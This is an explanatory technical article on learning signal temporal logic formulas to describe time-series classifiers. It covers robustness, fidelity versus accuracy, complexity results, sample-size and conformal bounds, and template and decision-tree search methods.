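# Describing a classifier's decisions with learned signal temporal logic formulas

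## What a signal temporal logic formula says, and how it can describe a classifier

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating properties of quantities that change over time, such as "the speed goes above 50 at some moment in the first ten seconds". Engineers use it to write requirements for machines and to check recordings against them. Researchers have also started with two groups of recordings and searched for a formula that separates them. If a trained classifier did the grouping, the formula can serve as a readable description of what the classifier responds to.

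A signal here means one or more numerical quantities, called channels, recorded over time. Examples include an electrocardiogram and a log of a car's road speed and engine speed. A time-series classifier takes a signal and returns one of a fixed list of answers, in the simplest case "fault" or "no fault". Such classifiers are used in industrial monitoring, digital health equipment and autonomous vehicles. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guided by Stars* that these classifiers are typically deep neural networks, whose reasons for an answer are opaque. They add that people find time series harder to interpret than images, because understanding a stretch of data often requires knowledge of the field it came from.

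*Explainability and reliability for automated dynamic decision systems* (Chiu, 2022) gives the example of a collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot to change direction slightly. The pilot would like to know the other aircraft's speed, heading and distance to judge whether to obey. Many explanation methods give a relevance score for every input value. These scores show which parts of the input the model was sensitive to, but the reader still has to guess which condition mattered there. A signal temporal logic formula states the condition by specifying the channel, the threshold and the time window.

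### From monitoring circuits to describing models

Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL in 2004 for monitoring continuous signals, such as the output of a simulation. Monitoring checks one behaviour at a time against a written property, so it can find faults but does not prove that the system has none. Older temporal logics could express the order and timing of statements that are true or false at each moment. STL added numerical comparisons, so the statements could be about quantities such as voltage or temperature.

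*Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, a later overview by Maler and Ničković, illustrates the logic with a stabilisation requirement. The size of a quantity x must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger fires, its size must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. A formula for this requirement determines exactly whether a given recording complies. This precision also makes STL attractive for explanation, since anyone can test a proposed description of a model on new signals and find where the description is wrong.

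### The parts of a formula

The smallest part of a formula is an atom, which compares a signal's value with a threshold at one moment, such as speed > 50. An atom can be true at some moments of a recording and false at others. The ordinary connectives AND (∧), OR (∨) and NOT (¬) combine atoms into larger conditions.

Time enters through two operators. EVENTUALLY requires a condition at some moment of a stated interval, and ALWAYS requires it at every moment of the interval. Their symbols are F and G (some authors draw a diamond and a box instead), with the interval in brackets:

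- F[0,10](speed > 50): at some moment in the first ten seconds the speed is above 50.
- G[0,10](speed > 50): throughout the first ten seconds the speed is above 50.

The bounds a and b are relative to the time of evaluation, which for a whole recording is its start. So F[a,b]φ holds at time t if φ holds at some moment between t + a and t + b, and G[a,b]φ holds at t if φ holds at every moment in that range.

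Chiu lists several requirements of this kind for a simulated automatic transmission. One is G[0,30](engine speed < 3000) ⇒ G[0,4](vehicle speed < 35), which means that if the engine stays below 3000 revolutions per minute for thirty seconds, the car must stay below 35 miles per hour for the first four of those seconds. The arrow adds nothing new to the language, because A ⇒ B is shorthand for (¬A) ∨ B.

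EVENTUALLY and ALWAYS can each be written in terms of the other using NOT. The speed never goes above 50 during an interval exactly when it is at or below 50 at every moment of the interval, so ¬F[a,b]φ is the same condition as G[a,b]¬φ. Chiu, like Maler and Ničković, uses this to define ALWAYS as "NOT EVENTUALLY NOT". Two learned formulas can therefore look different and mean the same thing.

Nesting temporal operators gives conditions that neither operator expresses alone, and their order matters. As an example, a signal x has ten samples, at times 0 to 9, and the atom is x > 20.

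- F[0,8]G[0,1](x > 20) requires two consecutive samples above 20, starting somewhere between times 0 and 8.
- G[0,8]F[0,1](x > 20) requires that every pair of consecutive samples contain at least one above 20.

A signal that alternates 19, 21, 19, 21 to the end satisfies the second formula but violates the first. A signal that begins 21, 21 and then stays at 19 satisfies the first but violates the second. With longer windows, the first pattern describes a quantity that reaches a level and holds it for a while, and the second describes one that keeps returning to a level. Researchers who search for formulas often build them from primitives, which are atoms placed under one or two temporal operators, as in these examples.

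When temporal operators are nested, the inner interval is measured from the time the outer operator is considering. For example, Ferfoglia and colleagues use F[0,10](T ≥ 25 ∧ G[0,60](T ≥ 22)) to express that a room reaches 25 degrees within ten minutes and then stays above 22 for an hour. The hour begins when the room reaches 25, so checking the formula can require seventy minutes of data.

STL has one more temporal operator, UNTIL, which requires one condition to hold up to the moment a second becomes true. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate* (2026) gives an example in which x₁ stays at or below zero until, within five time steps, x₂ reaches 2 and remains there for three steps. EVENTUALLY is the special case of UNTIL in which the first condition is always true. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang,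 Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves UNTIL out of its version of STL, and Chiu searches only over primitives built with EVENTUALLY and ALWAYS.

The original logic treats time as continuous, but recordings consist of samples. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) uses what it describes as the standard restriction to discrete time, under which "every moment" means every sample. A spike between two samples then goes undetected, which limits claims about the physical system. This matters less for claims about a classifier, which also receives only the samples.

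### Robustness: by how much a formula holds

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how narrowly a signal satisfies a formula. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) plot two signals that both satisfy the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within two time units". One of them only just reaches 10, and a little added noise makes it fail. Fainekos and Pappas therefore assign a number to each pair of formula and signal to measure this margin. They use an older logic, metric temporal logic. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) is another standard reference for the idea.

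The number is the robustness, written ρ. Its sign tells whether the signal satisfies the formula, and its size tells by what margin. For sampled signals the rules are short:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| x > c | x(t) − c |
| x < c | c − x(t) |
| ¬φ | the robustness of φ at t, with its sign changed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two robustness values at t |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two robustness values at t |
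| F[a,b]φ | the largest robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |
| G[a,b]φ | the smallest robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. EVENTUALLY is an OR over every moment in its interval, so it takes a maximum, and ALWAYS is the corresponding AND, so it takes a minimum.

The samples 18, 19, 21, 22, 20 at times 0 to 4 satisfy the formula "eventually above 20 AND always below 23", written F[0,4](x > 20) ∧ G[0,4](x < 23).

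| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 18 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 20 |
| x − 20 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 23 − x | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

EVENTUALLY takes the largest entry of the third row, 2. ALWAYS takes the smallest entry of the fourth row, 1. AND takes the smaller of these, so the robustness is min(2, 1) = 1. The signal satisfies the formula, and its robustness is set by the sample of 22 at time 3, one unit below the ceiling of 23. With a ceiling of 21, the same sample would give 21 − 22 = −1, and the signal would violate the formula with robustness −1.

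If a signal has robustness r > 0, then every signal that differs from it by less than r at all times also satisfies the formula, as Bombara, Vasile and colleagues state in *A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification using Signal Temporal Logic*. In the example, each of the five samples can shift by up to 0.99 in either direction and the formula still holds. Shifting the sample at time 3 up by exactly 1 gives 23, which is no longer below 23.

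Here the computed robustness equals the largest disturbance the signal can tolerate. Fainekos and Pappas prove that in general it is a lower bound, and it can be far too low. For example, the formula (x > 20) ∨ (x < 22) is true for every number, so no disturbance can make it false, yet the rules give it a robustness of only 1 at x = 21.

Papers differ in how they treat zero robustness and mixed units. A robustness of exactly zero does not determine whether a signal satisfies the formula. Ferfoglia and colleagues count it as satisfaction, while the classifier that Wang and colleagues define labels it negative. If a formula involves engine speed and road speed, its robustness is a minimum over values in revolutions per minute and miles per hour, and the channel with the smaller numbers will tend to decide the result. Chiu divides each atom's margin by the range of its channel, which keeps all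 values between −1 and 1.

Robustness does not measure a classifier's confidence. Suppose a neural network took the five samples above as input, and someone used the formula to describe that network. The robustness of 1 would guarantee that small disturbances leave the formula true, but the network might still change its answer after a disturbance of 0.1.

### Three uses of a learned formula

A formula is either true or false of a signal, so it is a binary classifier that labels a signal positive if it satisfies the formula and negative if not. Papers on learning STL formulas use this in three different ways, and results from one do not necessarily apply to another.

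Bombara and colleagues fit a formula to true labels. They start from recordings with a known class, such as ships that did or did not follow a safe route, and look for the formula with the lowest misclassification rate, which is the share of recordings it puts in the wrong class. Wang and colleagues define their error the same way. Accuracy is one minus that rate, or the share of signals on which a formula or model gives the true label. In this setting the formula is itself the classifier, with no other model involved, and it describes the difference between the two classes of recordings.

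Chiu fits a formula to a model's outputs. Chiu treats the model as a black box, observing its outputs for given inputs without using its internal workings. One of the two systems in the thesis is a neural network that gives collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft. Chiu searches for a formula that correctly describes the network's decisions, even when those decisions are bad.

The third use builds formulas into the model. Ferfoglia and colleagues compare each incoming signal with a set of STL formulas and compute the class from the results, so the explanation comes from the same calculation as the prediction. This removes much of the risk that the description is unrelated to the model, but some remains because the calculation involves many formulas and numerical weights, and the reader sees only a short selection.

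Descriptions also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the system chose third gear at a particular moment in a drive. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs of interest. Ferfoglia and colleagues note that formulas mined from labelled sets are global only, and they design their model to give both kinds. Chiu prefers local explanations, arguing that replacing a whole model with something simple, such as a small decision tree, is usually too imprecise. The local explanations in Chiu's thesis are called anchors. Signals that satisfy an anchor's formula nearly always get the same decision as the explained signal, but signals that violate it may get any decision.

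### Why accuracy is no substitute for fidelity

For the second use, the relevant score is fidelity, the share of signals drawn from a stated distribution on which the formula and the model give the same answer. Fidelity does not depend on the true labels. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) uses the term in this sense when it reviews rule-based approximations of neural classifiers and describes a balance between fidelity and the complexity of the rules. "Faithfulness" often refers to a different test. As *TimeSAE* (2026) describes it, researchers who work with relevance scores delete the supposedly important parts of the input and check whether the model's output changes. This tests whether those parts matter, but does not compare the model's answers with a formula's.

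Even if a classifier and a formula are both highly accurate, the formula's fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the classifier, can be lower than either accuracy. Suppose a binary classifier and a formula are each 90% accurate on the same 100 signals, so that each makes 10 mistakes. If they make the same 10 mistakes, they agree on all 100 signals, because each signal has only one possible wrong answer. If their mistakes all fall on different signals, they disagree on 20 and agree on 80. From the two accuracies alone, we can conclude only that fidelity is between 80% and 100%.

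Even agreement in the middle of that range is less impressive than it looks. If the formula and the model are each 90% accurate and make mistakes independently, both are right on 81% of signals and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image classifiers with human observers, points out that two highly accurate observers must agree on many trials by chance alone, and measures consistency by the agreement beyond that level. By this standard, a formula with 82% fidelity has captured nothing about which mistakes the model makes.

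People often want a description of a classifier to understand its mistakes. A formula that is 100% accurate has 90% fidelity to the 90% accurate model, because it disagrees with the model on every signal the model misclassifies. An engineer looking for the model's failure modes would learn nothing from it. A formula with perfect fidelity to the model reproduces its errors, so its accuracy is also 90%. Any change that made this formula more accurate would lower its fidelity.

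High fidelity can also mislead if the distribution is too narrow. Chiu warns that a model may do well on test data because it has picked up spurious correlations from the way the data were collected. Suppose all recordings of faulty machines came from one sensor that reads slightly high, and the faults also cause a brief temperature spike. The network may respond to the sensor's offset, while the search for a formula finds the spike. The formula and the network would then agree on almost all of these recordings, even though the formula misdescribes how the network decides. They would disagree only on signals that contain the offset or the spike but not both, such as recordings of faulty machines made with a second sensor.

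This is why the definition of fidelity includes a stated distribution. Fidelity of 95% on archived recordings and fidelity of 95% on random variants of one recording describe different sets of signals, so neither implies the other. Wang and colleagues study the corresponding problem for accuracy, where a formula learned under nominal conditions can become unreliable in deployment even though the rule behind the labels has not changed. With a black box, the supply of test signals has no fixed limit, because anyone who can generate a signal can run the model on it and compare the output with the formula's. However, any finite number of comparisons estimates the fidelity only with some sampling error.

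## What can be proved about a formula's agreement with a model

The sampling error depends on how many candidate formulas the search covered, so the calculation starts by counting them.

Suppose a signal has one channel and 21 samples, at times 0 to 20. An interval [a,b] can start at any sample and end at the same sample or a later one, which gives 21 × 22 / 2 = 231 intervals. With ten thresholds, two directions (above or below) and two temporal operators (EVENTUALLY and ALWAYS), there are 231 × 10 × 4 = 9,240 primitives. Joining two different primitives by AND gives 9,240 × 9,239 / 2 = 42,684,180 formulas. A few are duplicates, because the two operators mean the same thing on an interval of one sample.

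A computer can still try all of these by evaluating each primitive once on each signal, storing the answers and combining them. For 1,000 signals, this takes about 43 billion AND operations. But a second channel raises the number of pairs to 171 million, and a third primitive (with one channel) raises the number of formulas to 131 billion.

### Finding the smallest formula

Most theory on this search concerns linear temporal logic (LTL), an older relative of STL. LTL's basic statements are simply true or false at each step, and its operators have no time intervals. The standard problem is to decide whether some formula within a given size limit is true of every positive example and false of every negative one.

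The first study of this problem, *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021), proved that it is NP-complete for three fragments of LTL. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. A fast method would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

*Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) identifies which operators make the problem hard. It considers EVENTUALLY, ALWAYS, NEXT (the condition holds one step later), AND and OR, without negation. For a fixed set of basic statements, the problem can be solved in polynomial time unless the language contains one of four pairs: NEXT with AND, NEXT with OR, EVENTUALLY with AND, or ALWAYS with OR. Any of these pairs makes it NP-complete, even with only two or three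 basic statements. The paper also shows that, with s basic statements, there are at most (4s + 20)^k formulas of size k or less, where size counts every operator and basic statement. With three basic statements, this bound is about 34 million at size 5 and 10^15 at size 10.

These theorems do not automatically apply to STL, because a richer language may contain a shorter formula. For example, referring to the fifth step from now takes five nested NEXT operators in LTL but only the single operator F[5,5] in STL.

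*The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) proves that learning LTL formulas is NP-complete whenever the number of two-place operators, such as AND and OR, is unlimited. Several of its proofs start from the hitting-set problem, which is to find the smallest collection of elements that includes at least one from each set in a given list. The paper does not cover STL, but the simplest of these proofs uses only examples that never change over time, and it can be rebuilt for STL using channels.

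The example sets {1,3} and {1,2,4} can be encoded as two positive signals with four channels each. In the first, channels 1 and 3 stay at 1 and the others at 0. In the second, channels 1, 2 and 4 stay at 1 and channel 3 at 0. The only negative signal is 0 on every channel. The formula x₁ > 0.5 separates the positive signals from the negative one, and {1} is a hitting set because 1 belongs to both sets. In general, a formula that is true of a positive signal and false of the zero signal must mention a channel on which the two differ, and that channel is an element of the corresponding set. The channels in any separating formula therefore form a hitting set. Conversely, given any hitting set, joining the atoms xᵢ > 0.5 for its elements i with OR produces a separating formula. Temporal operators don't help, since the signals are constant.

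So finding the STL formula with the fewest atoms is at least as hard as finding the smallest hitting set. Mascle and colleagues cite a theorem that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a hitting set within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n of the smallest for any ε > 0, where n is the number of sets. The same limit then applies to the number of atoms, where n is the number of positive signals.

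This argument needs an unlimited number of channels, so it leaves the one-channel case open. In *Synthesizing Efficiently Monitorable Formulas in Metric Temporal Logic*, Raha, Roy and colleagues (2023) studied a logic closer to STL, with time intervals but no numerical thresholds. They showed that their version of the learning problem is in NP, meaning that proposed solutions are quick to check, and described the exact lower bounds as open.

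Restricting the formula's structure makes the search easier. Bordais and colleagues show that LTL learning takes only polynomial time if the number of binary operators is capped at a constant fixed in advance. Similarly, in the count above, allowing two primitives per formula makes the number of candidates grow with the square of the number of primitives rather than exponentially.

A limit on the formulas considered may exclude every suitable one. Raha and colleagues give an example with a limit on how far ahead a formula may look. A statement q is true for the first two seconds of the positive signal and false for the last two, and it is true for all four seconds of the negative signal. The formula must hold at every moment of the positive signal and fail at some moment of the negative one. No formula that looks at most one second ahead can do this, because every one-second stretch of the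 negative signal also occurs at the start of the positive one.

If formulas can be any length and no signal carries both labels, some STL formula always fits a finite set of signals perfectly. It can describe each positive signal by bounding every sample between two close thresholds, then join these descriptions with OR, which amounts to listing the positive recordings. Perfect agreement on the signals used in the search is therefore weak evidence of fidelity, and its strength depends on how many formulas the search could have chosen.

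### How many signals a fidelity claim needs

Start with a formula that someone fixed before seeing any test signals. They draw n independent signals from the chosen distribution, run the model on each, and find no disagreement with the formula. If the true fidelity were below 99%, each signal would produce a disagreement with probability above 0.01. The chance of seeing none would then be below 0.99^n, which is at most e^(−0.01n). Setting this to 0.05 gives

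n = ln(1/0.05) / 0.01 ≈ 300.

If a formula agrees with the model on all of 300 fresh signals, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its fidelity is at least 99%. The confidence level describes the test, which a formula with fidelity below 99% would pass less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular formula has a fidelity of at least 99%.

The test needs more signals if the formula is imperfect or the claim is stronger. Allowing one disagreement requires 473 signals, and supporting 99.9% fidelity with no disagreements requires about 3,000. Estimating an unknown fidelity to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 signals by Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average.

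The calculation is invalid if the same signals were also used to choose the formula. Suppose all 43 million candidates had a fidelity just below 99%. Each would have about a 5% chance of agreeing with the model on all 300 signals, so about two million would do so on average, and a search would return one of them.

The union bound corrects for this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. With N candidates, the probability that any candidate with fidelity below 99% survives n signals is therefore at most N × e^(−0.01n). Setting this to 0.05 gives

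n = (ln N + ln(1/0.05)) / 0.01.

For N = 42,684,180, the two logarithms are 17.57 and 3.00, so n is about 2,060. If the chosen formula agrees with the model on all 2,060 signals, the claim of 99% fidelity holds at 95% confidence, even though the search used the same signals. Because n grows with the logarithm of N, a much larger search needs only modestly more signals. Multiplying the number of candidates by ten adds about 230 signals, and the 131 billion formulas with three primitives need about 2,860 in total.

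The list of candidate formulas must be fixed before the search uses the data. This bound does not cover a method that tunes its thresholds continuously to the signals, because such a method has infinitely many candidates. With a black box, it is usually easier to search on one set of signals and then test the chosen formula on 300 new ones.

Both bounds hold only for the distribution that supplied the signals. A formula with 99% fidelity may disagree with the classifier on every signal of a kind that makes up 1% of the test distribution. If that kind makes up 20% of the signals in deployment, fidelity there falls to 80%. Drawing more signals from the original distribution would not remove this risk. The draws must also be independent. Three hundred overlapping windows cut from one drive contain much less information than one window from each of 300 drives.

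### What robustness guarantees

If a formula is true of a signal with robustness r, it stays true when every value in the signal changes by less than r. This guarantee doesn't depend on sampling and follows from the rules for computing robustness. The margin of each atom changes by less than r. NOT only changes a sign, and the smallest or largest of several numbers changes by no more than the largest change among them. The robustness of the whole formula therefore changes by less than r and stays above zero.

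This argument does not involve the model, so the classifier's output can change even when the formula's truth value does not. On the earlier samples 18, 19, 21, 22, 20, the formula F[0,4](x > 20) ∧ G[0,4](x < 23) has robustness 1. Suppose the classifier outputs "yes" when the average of the five samples is above 19.95. The average is 20, so the formula and classifier agree. Lowering every sample by 0.1 reduces the average to 19.9, which changes the classifier's output to "no", but the formula remains true and its robustness rises to 1.1.

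Guaranteeing that the formula and the classifier agree on nearby signals also requires a proof about the classifier. If the classifier provably keeps its answer for all changes smaller than s, the two agree on every signal whose distance from the original is less than both r and s. Without that proof, one can only sample nearby signals and query the classifier, so the bounds above apply again. The search for anchors uses this kind of sampling for one decision at a time.

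### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a single predicted label with a set of labels. The user picks an error level α, and the set contains the right label with probability at least 1 − α. Researchers have recently applied it to learned STL formulas in four steps.

1. They split the labelled signals into a training set, a calibration set and a test set, and learn a formula from the training set alone.
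2. They choose a score for how badly a signal fits a label. A simple one is −Yρ, where Y is +1 or −1 for the label and ρ is the formula's robustness. It is negative if the formula gives that label and positive if it doesn't.
3. They compute the score of each of the n calibration signals with its known label, sort the scores, and take the k-th smallest as a threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If k exceeds n, the threshold is infinite.
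4. For a new signal, they compute the score of every possible label and keep the labels whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration signals have scores −5, −4, −4, −3, −2, −2, −1, 0.5 and 2, and α is 0.2. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest score, 0.5. A new signal with robustness 3 scores −3 for the positive label and 3 for the negative one, so its set contains only "positive". A signal with robustness 0.2 scores −0.2 and 0.2, so its set contains both labels. The formula still classifies that signal as positive, but the calibration data do not support relying on that label.

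The guarantee assumes that the calibration signals and the new signal are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new signal's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. With probability at least 80%, it is among the eight smallest, and the prediction set then contains the correct label. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so it can be lower for a particular set.

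Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, replace the simple score with one that does not depend on the units of measurement. They use part of the calibration set to compute a margin, which they describe as the smallest distance from zero among the robustness values of correctly classified signals. Their equation, however, takes the minimum over all signals, so one misclassified signal would make the margin zero. The score is 0 if the robustness is beyond the margin on the label's side of zero, 1 if it is within the margin, and a large number if it is beyond the margin on the wrong side.

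They also bring the conformal step into training. They start from TLINet, a neural network whose parameters encode an STL formula, and replace the step's sorting and counting with smooth approximations, so that training can favour formulas that fit the true label well and the false label badly. The guarantee does not hold for the smooth version, so they apply the exact procedure after training.

The data are simulated robot-arm movements, 2,000 for each of two tasks, split 60/20/20. In the first task, the arm places a block in a basket without crossing a barrier. The learned formula requires the arm's position to stay inside a rectangle from time 17 to 19. It misclassifies 0.5% of the 400 test movements (about two), compared with 1.25% (about five) for TLINet alone. In the harder task, placing block A and then block B, the error rate is 2.18% for the learned formula and 5.38% for TLINet alone.

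Li and colleagues also report that the sets for the first task contain one label on average for α as low as 0.005. The sample size may explain this limit. If they split the 400 calibration movements equally between the margin and the scores, they had 200 scores. In that case, k exceeds n for any α below 1/201, which is just under 0.005, and every set contains both labels however good the formula is.

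The formula for the second task requires block A to stay inside a rectangle from time 24 to 38 and does not mention block B. Li and colleagues regard this as a simplified but sufficient specification, because A's position is enough to classify their data accurately. However, a movement that places A correctly but drops B outside the basket would satisfy the formula and fail the task. The conformal guarantee still holds if such movements are possible, provided they are as rare in use as in calibration.

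### When the new signals come from elsewhere

If the mix of signals changes in deployment, exchangeability fails. Wang and colleagues address covariate shift, where the mix changes but the rule behind the labels does not. They use the simple score −Yρ but weight each calibration signal by how common such signals are in deployment relative to training. The threshold is then a weighted quantile, the value below which a share 1 − α of the total weight lies.

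The claimed 1 − α guarantee covers only the ideal weights, which nobody knows in practice, and not the estimates used in their place. The estimation method compares a signal's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training data with the same distance in a small deployment set, and then clips extreme values. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If ten of 100 calibration signals have weight 9.1 and the other 90 have weight 0.1, the effective sample size is only about 12.

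Wang and colleagues also retrain the formula with the deployment set before calibrating. The retrained formula gives smaller prediction sets at the same α on ship tracks and robot movements. Weighting made little difference, as weighted and ordinary calibration produced nearly the same curves. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining had already made the two distributions of scores similar, so the experiments are better evidence for retraining than for weighting. Their table of error rates is hard to use because it lists 1.25 and 0.07 for the same formula under two conditions and seems to mix percentages with fractions.

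### Many classes, and formulas that their own class violates

A single threshold can also hide poor results for one class behind good results for the others. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore compute a separate threshold from each class's calibration signals. In their experiments, each class has one formula, which its own signals should satisfy and all other signals should violate. To classify a signal, they add up, for each class, the absolute values of the robustness values that would have the wrong sign if the signal belonged to that class. They predict the class with the smallest total and use the same total as the conformal score.

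They tested this on ship tracks with three classes, synthetic tracks with seven, and robot movements from the CALVIN benchmark with twelve. The last two columns below give the share of signals whose set contains the true class, for the class that did worst under a shared threshold. The target is 90%.

| Data | Accuracy | Signals that satisfy and violate all formulas as intended | Worst class, shared threshold | Same class, own threshold |
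|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship tracks | 96.0% | 79.7% | 79.4% | about 92% |
| Synthetic tracks | 99.5% | 69.5% | 46.0% | 87.2% |
| CALVIN | 89.5% | 56.8% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Separate thresholds remove most of the shortfall. The remaining gaps are consistent with the theorem, which is about the average over calibration sets. CALVIN has only 456 calibration movements for twelve classes, or 38 per class, so its thresholds are coarse. Its average prediction set also grows from 1.13 to 1.25 classes.

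The gap between the second and third columns matters more for anyone who wants to read the formulas as descriptions. No test movement in CALVIN's "rotate" class satisfies the formula for that class, because the learned height limit lies slightly outside the range of the recorded movements. The classifier still labels 71% of these movements correctly, because the other formulas fit them even worse. Wang and colleagues state that their guarantee covers whether the true label is included, not whether any formula is satisfied.

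### From true labels to a model's answers

All three papers calibrate on true labels, such as whether the robot completed its task. Their guarantees therefore cover accuracy but do not cover fidelity to another model. For example, if every prediction set contained only the true label, the guarantee would hold, but the sets would never contain the output of a network that is always wrong.

The mathematics does not depend on where the labels come from, so someone who wants to describe a network can run it on the calibration signals and use its predictions as the labels. The same four steps then give sets that contain the network's prediction with probability at least 1 − α, for new signals from the same distribution.

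With two classes and the simple score, this also gives a lower bound on fidelity. If a set contains exactly one label, it is the formula's label. The formula and the network can then disagree only if the network's label lies outside the set, which has probability at most α, or if the set contains both labels. Fidelity is therefore at least 1 − α minus the share of two-label sets, averaged over calibration sets. With α = 0.05 and two labels in 10% of sets, the bound is 85%. Counting disagreements on fresh signals is a more direct way to estimate fidelity, but two-label sets also identify individual signals for which the formula's label is a poor guide to the network's.

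## Searching for atoms and structure in labelled recordings

Fitting a formula to labelled recordings involves two searches. One finds the structure, meaning which operators to use, how to nest them and how to join them with AND and OR. The other finds each atom's channel, direction (above or below) and threshold, along with the start and end times of its interval. A computer can list the possible structures one by one, but thresholds and times can be any real number, so it needs a different method to find them.

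Templates separate the search for a formula's structure from the search for its numbers. The template F[a,b](x > c) has a fixed structure and three blanks, and setting a = 0, b = 10 and c = 50 turns it into F[0,10](x > 50). In most early work, an engineer wrote the template and an optimiser filled in the blanks. As Bombara and colleagues point out, the engineer then has to know in advance what kind of property to look for.

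### Growing a template one atom at a time

In *Temporal Logic Inference for Classification and Prediction from Data* (2014), Kong, Jones and colleagues presented what they believed was the first method to find both the structure and the numerical parameters of an STL formula. Their templates have the form F[0,τ)(cause ⇒ effect). The cause and the effect each consist of atoms under EVENTUALLY or ALWAYS, joined by AND and OR. The search has five steps.

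1. Cut each signal down to its final part (the second half, in both of their experiments) and look there for an effect formula that separates the two classes.
2. List every template with a single atom. With four channels, two directions and two temporal operators, there are 16.
3. Fill the blanks of each template by simulated annealing. This method makes random changes to the numbers, keeps every improvement, and sometimes accepts a worse setting so as not to get stuck.
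4. Stop if a formula's error rate is low enough. Otherwise, discard the worst templates, join the remaining ones in pairs to make longer templates, and return to step 3.
5. Keep the effect template and repeat the search on the full signals to find the cause.

The score in step 3 combines a loss based on robustness with a penalty for each atom. A count of mistakes would work badly because most small changes to a threshold leave the count the same, which gives the optimiser no direction to move in. Step 4 uses the fact that some templates are stricter than others. A ∧ B is harder to satisfy than A, A ∨ B is easier, and ALWAYS is stricter than EVENTUALLY on the same interval.

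In the first experiment, a rancher tracks simulated cattle as they move to a new pasture, and some stray through a gap in a fence onto a neighbour's land. From 600 tracks, the program learned the effect formula G[0,3.02)(y < 47.56), which means that in the final part of the track the animal's y coordinate stays below 47.56 metres for about three minutes. The formula misclassified no tracks, and the search took 305 seconds. Eight of the 16 single-atom templates had an error rate of exactly 14%. That is probably the share of straying cattle, in which case a formula that is never true would have the same error rate.

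Finding the cause took another 643 seconds and produced

F[0,12)((G[0,0.65)(x ≥ 25.00) ∧ G[0,8)(y < 58.99)) ⇒ G[8.98,12)(y < 47.56)).

The gap in the fence is at x = 25, y = 60, so the program recovered its position almost exactly from the tracks alone. Kong and colleagues again report zero error, but that cannot be right for the formula as printed. An implication is true whenever its first part is false. The cattle start at random positions with y between 40 and 100. Any animal that starts with y above 58.99 makes the first part false at time 0, so it satisfies the whole formula wherever it goes next. Replacing the arrow with AND would express the intended pattern, in which the animal passes the gap and then stays on the neighbour's land.

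The second experiment used 600 simulated signals from an engineered gene network in which one protein, tetR, suppresses another, RFP. The learned formula has the same form and is intended to mean that if tetR stays at or above 23,209 for 340 time units, RFP is below 13,479 from 188 to 323 time units later. A signal with little tetR also satisfies this formula, although its RFP is high. The two searches took 494 and 694 seconds.

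### Growing a tree of tests

Each new atom adds blanks to the template, and the optimiser has to fill all of them together. In 2016, Bombara and colleagues avoided this by choosing one primitive at a time and arranging the primitives in a decision tree. Each internal node tests one primitive, sending signals that satisfy it down one branch and the rest down the other. Every path ends in a leaf with a class label.

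1. Take the signals that have reached the current node. If nearly all belong to one class, or the tree has reached its maximum depth, make the node a leaf and label it with the majority class.
2. Otherwise, for every combination of channel, direction and operator, find the threshold and interval that best separate the two classes.
3. Put the best of these primitives at the node, split the signals, and repeat the procedure on each branch.

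With simple primitives, step 2 involves four problems per channel, each with three unknown parameters, however large the tree grows. The problems also get easier deeper in the tree because fewer signals reach each node. The drawback is that the algorithm never reconsiders an earlier choice.

The best split is the one with the largest gain, which is the impurity before the split minus the average impurity of the two branches, weighted by the share of signals in each. Impurity measures how mixed the classes are at a node, and is zero if all the signals there belong to one class. Misclassification gain uses the share of signals outside the majority class as the impurity. Information gain uses entropy, −p log₂ p − q log₂ q, where p and q are the shares of the two classes.

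Suppose there are 100 temperature recordings, 50 from faulty machines and 50 from normal ones, and two candidates for the first test.

| Candidate | Satisfy it | Violate it | Misclassification gain | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F[0,10](T > 80) | 30 faulty, 0 normal | 20 faulty, 50 normal | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| F[0,10](T > 70) | 40 faulty, 10 normal | 10 faulty, 40 normal | 0.30 | 0.28 |

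Either test on its own misclassifies 20 recordings, so the misclassification gains are equal. Information gain is higher for the threshold of 80, because that test puts 30 recordings of a single class in one branch and leaves only the other branch to split further.

The root of the tree tests F[0,10](T > 80), and every recording that satisfies it goes to a leaf labelled "faulty". Suppose the best test for the other 70 recordings is G[20,30](T > 60), which 18 faulty recordings and 1 normal one satisfy. The algorithm labels those 19 recordings "faulty" and the remaining 51 "normal". The finished tree therefore mislabels one normal recording as faulty and two faulty recordings as normal.

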